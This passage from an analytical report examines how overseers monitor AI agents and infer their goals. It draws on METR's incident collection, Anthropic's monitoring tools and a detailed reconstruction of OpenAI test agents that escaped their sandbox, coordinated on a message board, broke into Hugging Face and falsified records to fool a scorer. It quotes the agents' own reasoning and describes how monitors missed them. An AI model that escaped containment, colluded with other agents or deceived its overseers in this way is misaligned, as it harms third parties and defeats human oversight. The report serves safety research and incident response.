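If these shares and the 1.2% refer to the same traffic, fewer than 1 flag in 50 concerned any of the four behaviours. Without the second stage, researchers would spend nearly all their review time on flags unrelated to these behaviours.

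The monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. Anthropic adds that the attempts to get around restrictions were never subtle. This may be accurate, but a monitor that caught only unsubtle attempts would produce the same report. Anthropic acknowledges that the system doesn't cover some agent use and can be disabled in simple ways, but thinks its models are unlikely to exploit these weaknesses.

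The monitoring found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Before allowing staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic again reported that internal monitoring had caught rare cases of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, working around safeguards.

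When one Claude model monitors another, the two could also collude, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from two other settings where Claude models act as monitors or scorers. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by methods that did not rely on the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also gave Claude models chances to overlook bad behaviour by a copy of themselves and saw nothing concerning, but these tests were small, probably unrealistic and mostly graded by another Claude model.

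### METR's 44 incidents

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models and information for the report, which includes 44 incidents from several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

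METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). The agent did both in 25 incidents. METR does not give a total for deception alone. In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
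|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview | 21 |
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from this collection. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests, and chose the 18 incidents from those tests that were most interesting in a quick review. Most of the other incidents come from Anthropic, which may only mean that it publishes more.

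None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. However, the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe ones.

METR assigns each incident to a tier according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which is easier to assess than what the agent wanted. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier. However, deciding whether to include an incident still requires a judgment about the agent's aims, because the agent must have acted deliberately.

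METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher who stood in for an AI agent at Anthropic got past the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This agrees with the experiments in which monitors did better when they could read an agent's reasoning.

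METR also concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped limits in order to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knows of no agent that took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including whether copies of a model had colluded. METR also wants independent researchers to be able to run the models again in similar situations, which would let them test competing explanations when the records alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

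### An aim that no single agent revealed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people set the aim. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

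The operators' software divided the campaign into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators had told Claude that it was helping with defensive security testing. The software also kept track of the campaign and combined the results from many sessions.

Goal ascription could go wrong here even if it described each agent correctly. If all an agent had learned was that it was testing a client's defences, an overseer following Dennett's rules would conclude that this was its goal. That conclusion would predict the agent's next step well, but the overseer had to look beyond any one agent's task to discover that the operation as a whole was espionage.

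Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the campaign had begun. The company does not describe the alert in detail. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. They used the volume and speed of requests, at times several per second, to show that software was running the campaign with little human involvement. Such patterns in a trace can show that activity is automated without showing its purpose. Anthropic has since improved its detectors for cyberattacks and begun developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

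### One run and many runs

A monitor that reads a whole run would have the same difficulty as one that reads single actions if the plan is spread over several runs. Suppose each agent in the purchasing pipeline has its own session, and the overseer's monitor reads each session in full. The researcher's session contains three quotes and a recommendation, and the reviewer's contains a request and a quick approval. The monitor might flag the reviewer as careless, but it can't detect that both agents' actions favoured Cedar, because no session contains both sets of actions.

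A plan can also be spread over time. If the pipeline places 30 orders in separate runs and overpays Cedar by $300 each time, the office loses $9,000. But a monitor that checks each order with no record of earlier ones sees only a small difference and perhaps a plausible reason for it.

Anthropic recognises in its risk report that a model with consistent aims of its own might take small actions in one session to make something more serious possible later. In one exercise, it tested its methods on a model trained to misbehave only after several linked sessions. The pre-release audit missed the problem, but the monitoring system detects the harmful behaviour when it occurs. So a monitor that reads runs separately can still catch a long plan if one step is visibly harmful. If no step is, Hu and Wang's limit applies, and the overseer needs information from more than one run.

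### Systems that link runs

Anthropic has used at least two systems that analyse many runs together to find misuse by people. The first, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), groups similar conversations, and Anthropic also uses it to study how people use Claude in general. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by describing the task. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, groups those that are close together, and has a model write a title and description for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time.

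Clio has found coordination that was invisible in single conversations. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In some of the schemes Clio found, the wording varied enough to get past a search for matching text.

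*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the second system, which starts from a single user and monitors Claude agents that operate a computer. A language model summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries into a report on what the user is doing, with references to typical interactions that a person can check. The monitor can distinguish a company testing a website from a "click farm", which defrauds advertisers by clicking repeatedly, even though the individual clicks look the same.

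The second system is designed to infer goals, since the model has to record the user's intent in every summary. The model must also report obvious harm of kinds its instructions don't list. In use, the monitor flagged attempts to buy dangerous materials that the instructions had not covered.

Anthropic also has tools that link accounts through technical clues. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleges that three competitors used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its answers. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis and looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised a pattern when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through such patterns and through clues such as shared payment methods, matching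 timing and network addresses. The content of the prompts suggested what the accounts were for.

These ways of linking runs would not be equally useful for the purchasing pipeline.

| Method | What it brings together | Likely result for the purchasing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | Similar conversations from many accounts | May group repeated recommendations of Cedar, but put approvals in another group |
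| Summaries of one user's activity | Different tasks under the same account | Can connect the researcher and the reviewer if the summaries mention Cedar |
| Technical clues | Accounts with matching payments, timing or addresses | Adds little, because the agents openly share an account |

The second method fits a divided plan best, because the agents' contributions may look nothing alike, but it depends on the summaries. Members of Anthropic's safety team judged that 96% of the summaries they checked were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. That test doesn't show whether the summaries keep details that matter only when combined with another run. For example, a summary of the reviewer's session could accurately describe an approved furniture order but leave out the supplier's name.

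### What linking runs costs

The computing cost can be low. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Long agent runs would cost more to summarise.

Loss of privacy is harder to avoid, because an overseer can't act on a link between accounts without knowing which accounts they are. When Anthropic uses Clio to research how people use Claude, Clio leaves private details out of its summaries, discards small groups and removes any group description that still contains private information. A check of this process on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to such summaries, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from them. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the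 minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The technical clues can reveal even more, and Anthropic says it traced some of the fraudulent accounts to particular researchers at one competitor.

Privacy agreements also limit which runs the overseer can link. Clio excludes some trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data, so it can't connect their runs to anyone else's.

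Linking runs can also cause false alarms, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of runs. A set of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 50 false links. The number would probably be higher if the runs used copies of the same model, since copies tend to behave alike.

Neither group of researchers gives a false positive rate for the links between runs. People make the decision in both systems. Sumers and colleagues had reviewers read the interactions that a report cited, along with a random sample of the user's other interactions. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts that Clio has grouped together, since some users in a suspicious group may have done nothing wrong.

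Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't establish a user's intentions and isn't useful for finding rare events, however serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Three agents that conspired over a single order would probably leave too little data for Clio to group.

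## Incident report: what alerts showed during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, and they went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. They left plenty of data, some of which reached OpenAI's staff weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the times of the main alerts and describes how staff responded.

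### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers intended to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents could still download software from an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

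An alert whenever an agent wrote a file to Artifactory might have exposed the board, because Artifactory was there for downloading software. OpenAI dates the first such file to 20 April, about five weeks before its first recorded sighting of the board. As with the rule about the lowest quote in the purchasing pipeline, somebody would have had to think of this alert beforehand. A rule against break-ins would not have exposed the board, because the agents wrote their first notes with credentials OpenAI had given them.

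| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Reports no action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
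| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, an alert led responders to discover that someone had gained administrator access | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reports no alert | Reports no action |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity connected with Artifactory | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

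After the repairs of early July, the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, but an agent reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. That afternoon the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied credentials, private data and program code.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. It was not about the Hugging Face attack, whose last recorded action was nearly six days earlier. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud service. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

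OpenAI still had to discover that the two incidents were connected. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a worried customer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI recognised the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had taken. Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack. The two companies found the connection by comparing their records, not through a monitor.

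### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face didn't know about the test when it detected the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in the signals from its security systems. Several signals taken together exposed the attack. The company correctly concluded that autonomous AI agents were responsible, though it didn't yet know which model they ran on.

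According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack. Nobody raised their priority or combined them in time to keep the agents out. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, more than two days after the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

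The company's full reconstruction is in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A blog post, Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), quotes the summary at length. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
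| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

An alarm based on the amount of activity would have been most likely to go off on 11 July, when the agents were already getting in. The best day to catch them was 10 July, one of the quietest days.

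Investigators established these figures afterwards, using more information than Hugging Face's monitors could have seen at the time. The information about the agents' actions comes from logs they left on a machine that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while it was stopping the attack and matched them with its own. The victim of another attack might not be able to get such logs.

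Hugging Face also used language models to read the logs. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the logs, which contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Agents had encoded some of the material, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found.

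A count of suspicious commands would also have been misleading. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. One investigator noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services included a setting that only simulated its effect. A rule that matched only the command's name would have reported these simulations as attempts to destroy something.

Hugging Face could act without knowing the agents' goals, because any outsider who runs commands on its servers is an intruder. OpenAI's responders had a harder decision, because they were watching agents that were supposed to be hacking something and had to judge whether this particular hacking was part of the test.

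### A failure of judgement or of authority

On one reading of the incident, OpenAI's trace-level alerts worked, but its staff misjudged the purpose of the activity. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the run could continue on 27 June. They may have mistaken the port sweep for normal test behaviour, which would be understandable because a sweep might be part of the assigned task in a hacking test.

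The repairs of 5 and 6 July are better evidence for this reading. Staff blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the main flaw to Artifactory's developer. That would have been a good response to faulty software. But someone who had ascribed a goal to the agents, such as getting outside help with tests they couldn't solve, would have expected them to look for another route. Dennett's intentional stance is useful for making this kind of prediction.

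The alerts did not work very well, which weakens this reading. They flagged a port sweep, a crash and some odd account activity, but not the message board, the internet access or the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 5 July came only because the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

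Others blame the way OpenAI handled the warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasizes how early some of the warnings came, starting with the sighting in late May.

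The strongest evidence for this second reading is that people at OpenAI already knew about the message board. A team had seen it in May, and the responders of 27 June had found it again. Yet on 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or why it mattered. A better monitor could have flagged the board again, but that would not have ensured that someone with the authority and inclination to stop the tests heard about it.

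OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

The second reading explains May and June better. By then, a rule that stopped any run with forbidden internet access would have been enough, without anyone working out why the agents wanted it. OpenAI allowed some runs limited access, so the rule would have had to account for each run's permissions. Both this rule and a monitor that inferred the agents' goals perfectly would have needed a way to stop the run or alert somebody who would.

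The first reading better explains the decision to resume testing on 7 July. This time, people with authority took the service down, and then let the tests restart without understanding what the agents had been doing with it. But poor escalation contributed to that misunderstanding, because the leaders did not have the June responders' findings. Neither reading explains the lack of alerts from 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI had no suitable monitor running.

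### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It bases this claim on tests from after the incident. The tests also covered two other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products but had not applied to ExploitGym.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What OpenAI tested it on | Reported result |
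|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Text about dangerous cybersecurity tasks | ExploitGym answers | Would have flagged the high-risk answers as unsafe |
| Auto-review | Tool calls that need elevated permissions | A set of runs from the incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions | Activity related to the incident | "Very effective" |

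OpenAI gives no false positive rate for any of the three. It also gives no detection rate or number of runs for the chain-of-thought monitors.

The classifiers' result shows why false positives matter here. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so a classifier that flags an agent's answers as unsafe may do so whether the agent stays within the test or attacks another company. Runs that stay within the test are hard negatives, the harmless cases that Abbasi and colleagues found so damaging to a detector's precision. A monitor for such tests is useful only if it can distinguish these runs from real attacks.

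The tests also had the benefit of hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say whether the deployed monitors include those adjustments, or whether it tested them on runs it hadn't used for tuning. If it tuned and tested the monitors on the same runs, the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different incident.

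These agents were also easy to monitor. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A keyword search might have found that sentence. GPT-6 Astra leaves more out of its reasoning, so the same monitor would probably catch less if Astra behaved the same way.

Even if the claim is right, a day's warning is short compared with what OpenAI already had. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came early on 11 July, so the claim implies a page by early on 10 July. The port-sweep alert came 14 days before the leak, and the sighting of the board came about six weeks before it. The monitor's page might still have been more effective, because an agent's own account of breaking into an outside system is harder to dismiss than a port sweep. Responders would also have had enough time to act, since when they decided to stop the runs on 19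 July, they started within six hours of the alert.

Spotting misbehaviour in a run that investigators already know to be bad is easier than raising useful alerts across millions of runs. OpenAI's investigation did search millions of runs, but a search after the fact can tolerate many false positives because nobody has to respond to them immediately. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs a day and wrongly pages staff for 1 in 1,000 of them. If each of those 1,000 false pages takes half an hour to check, staff would spend 500 hours a day on them, which would require about 21 people on duty at all times.

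OpenAI could reasonably answer that many agents took part and the monitor needed to catch only one. Suppose the company sets the threshold so high that the monitor catches just 10% of bad runs. If 50 agents misbehave, the chance of catching at least one is still 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

That calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but they may not be, because copies of one model tend to write alike. If the monitor misses one agent's wording, it may miss all 50 agents. False alarms can also come in groups, since a single broken test could lead thousands of harmless agents to write about getting around it. Counting the monitor's pages in an ordinary week would be a better test of its usefulness than replaying the incident again.

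### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. OpenAI says these monitors look for behavior including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. The requirement would fill the gap of 8 to 19 July, when the problem was more that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning than that one had misread the evidence.

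The new rules for responding to alerts address the earlier failures. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert was mistaken. The port sweep was real, so the rule would have stopped the run, but only if the sweep had counted as severe. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

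Some of the other changes are purely trace-level. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run its tests, automated checks that its alarms still work, and tripwires, which are decoys that a legitimate process has no reason to touch. A tripwire can have a very low false positive rate even in a hacking test, if the decoy is well outside what the test asks for. If an agent touched one, responders would know it had gone out of bounds without having to infer its goal.

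OpenAI's reviews of past training runs suggest that monitors should also grade the severity of what they find, because counting alerts alone can miss a rise in serious cases. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

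According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had already improved its monitoring and was examining agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. Several other measures were unfinished when OpenAI announced them in late August, including a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Until that system is ready, someone still has to answer the page and decide to stop the run.

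## Incident report: what investigators inferred about the agents' aims

OpenAI's responders could not tell from their alerts what the agents were trying to do. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later tried to work it out from the records. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August, and described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, so that they could make cheating look legitimate.

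### Searching the records and reading them for motives

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and many ran to millions of tokens.

The way OpenAI selected transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of a break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and after two visits the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a plain text search of the records of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July, looking for the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could then trace nearly every message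 to the agent that wrote it and follow a project from one agent to the next.

To check for gaps in their data, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages from the board at random. An AI analyst traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them, and another six to agents that had probably written them. The team concludes that its data covers nearly all the agents that used the board, and a bit over 90% of what those agents did there.

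Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. It picked out passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts studied the results and wrote them up, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. That is over 150 times what the MAST judge had cost per trace.

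| What the investigators wanted to know | How they found out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents used the board | Text search | 1,196 transcripts |
| How many messages asked a question or made a request | Text patterns | 19,261 |
| How many messages organised work, for example by assigning or vetoing it | Text patterns | 3,810 |
| How many agents joined the attack | Language model reading actions and reasoning | About 700 |
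| Which project a message served | Language model reading the message in context | 56 kinds of work, merged into a few groups |
| Why agents joined the attack | Language model reading the agents' reasoning | Mostly to learn about the scorer |

The last three results depend on judgements about purpose. Even the count of 700 does, because it includes agents that only looked for exposed passwords, if they were clearly doing so for the attack. The model couldn't reliably distinguish work on fooling the scorer from work on falsifying records, so the investigators merged the two groups. This confusion is unsurprising, because the agents falsified records to fool the scorer.

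One search pattern was meant to find signals that agents had set up for the scorer to trigger. It found 351, but Wijk and colleagues think most were false positives, because the text of a signal did not show whether the scorer or the agent itself had triggered it. Better records helped the investigators correct a misinterpretation. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

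### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that founded the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and on 8 July it left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI was running. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

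About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when other coordinators became more active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work from this coordinator, either directly or through agents it had delegated to. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere between about 15% and 50%.

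The coordinator therefore had wide influence, but it did not command the group. Other agents issued most of the assignments, and others led the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also developed rules for shared resources that let an agent own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it was the one that had originally found the stolen Hugging Face passwords.

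These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another told everyone to hold off, but somebody overwrote its work anyway, and it reacted furiously. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

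On the morning of 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. These agents were already helping one another cheat, so the figure doesn't show how many of the tens of thousands that never found the board would have joined.

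### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, an early account written in July, said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had assumed the same. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists the agents' goals among five things she had been very wrong about.

She changed her mind because the agents already had the answers. Within about four hours of the board's first message, they had found and confirmed a way to work out the hidden answer to any ExploitGym task. Agents whose only goal was to get answers would have submitted them and stopped, but these kept working for days.

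The explanation is that the agents falsely believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the answer by breaking in as instructed. They had gathered this from the published paper about ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Dennett asks for a special explanation when we ascribe a false belief, and the paper provides one. An agent that wants to pass and holds this belief has good reason to find out how the scorer works, and many of the agents hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help.

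The investigators also had an AI analyst read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining. The analyst could attribute more than one motive to each agent.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
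| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These counts do little to separate the two explanations, because most agents must have had both of the top motives. When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider the two hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's run to see how the scorer had treated it, and they had no time to check the labels in detail. The agents' failure to stop once they had the answers is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how a language model labelled their reasoning.

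A more innocent explanation is that the agents thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the test, much as the shopping agent in Meta's examples was mistaken when it was hijacked. The investigators looked for this in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of the test. Agents often wrote that it was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part and another avoided deleting anything, but these concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators also searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

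### Testing for a group goal

Inferring a group goal is justified only if it predicts more than the members' separate goals do. The attack by 700 agents on the same company is therefore weak evidence of a group goal. Nearly all of them wanted to pass, believed the same obstacle stood in their way, and could have used the same trick to get past it. Agents with only those separate goals would also have joined the attack.

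It is harder to explain why so few agents left the work to others. Any agent could use a discovery posted on the board, whether or not it had contributed, so agents that cared only about their own tasks should often have waited for others to make discoveries. Wijk and colleagues did not notice this happening. Agents preferred projects that would help with their own tasks, and a few worked on nothing else, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades were very rare.

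The most striking evidence comes from experiments in which agents risked their own tasks. Some of these experiments were meant to show how the scorer worked, but the results would appear only after the agent that volunteered had submitted its answer and finished its run, so only other agents could use them. The volunteer could also fail its own task if the experiment went wrong, so an agent with no interest in the others had no reason to take part.

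Many of the volunteers had little to lose, though. Agents that had seen the answer illegitimately called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find this in their transcripts and fail them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra said that agents recruited for the experiments had typically also used up most of their budgets.

The mixture of objectives that Nakamura and colleagues use to define collusion helps to show how much these sacrifices prove. If λ is the weight an agent gives to the group, it should volunteer when

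λ × benefit to the others > (1 − λ) × loss to itself.

An agent that thinks it has already failed expects to lose nothing by making a sacrifice, so even a tiny λ is enough to explain it. The sacrifice shows that the agent gives the group some weight, but not how much. Investigators can learn more only from agents that had something to lose.

| Agent | What it thought it could lose | What it did |
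|---|---|---|
| A "poisoned" agent with a very large remaining budget | Its remaining chance of passing, which it thought might already be near zero | Hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to |
| KAM1196A, also "poisoned" | Its remaining budget | Promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and apparently gave in under pressure |
| 49903, which had invented this kind of experiment | A pass that it thought likely | Withdrew minutes before submitting |

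The last agent was more than 90% confident in its answer, estimated a more than 10% risk that the experiment would ruin its submission, and decided to keep things simple. These cases suggest that agents gave some weight to the group but held back when they expected to pass on their own. The cases are weak evidence, because AI analysts picked them from hundreds of others, and the agent that withdrew also thought the experiment would be of little use.

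If the agents shared a group goal, we would also expect members to step in when one of them failed. This happened at least once on the board. A team had prepared a file for one of its schemes, and the file vanished while its owner was not responding. A teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown so that the others could object, and then put the copy in place. The owner later came back and thanked it. A group agent would act this way, but the teammates may each have wanted the file for their own tasks, and then separate goals would have led to the same rescue.

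At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs. They included all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators of the attack, so the stoppage was close to an experiment in removing the group's leaders. Activity fell sharply. By the next day, however, other agents were coordinating the survivors, who turned back to OpenAI's download service and gained administrator access to it. The organisation therefore outlasted its leaders, as would be expected of a group agent. The comparison is rough, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack was producing little information about the scorer anyway.

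The goal that best fits the board as a whole is finding a way past the scorer that would work for everyone. Unlike the agents' separate goals, it predicts that the founder would hand over its notes and that agents would run experiments that could help only others. This shared goal was weaker than a company's or a court's, since members sometimes ignored the rules or put their own tasks first.

### The explanation from training and test design

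An overseer taking the design stance would start with what OpenAI had built. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had such tasks, and that their training had made them very persistent. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

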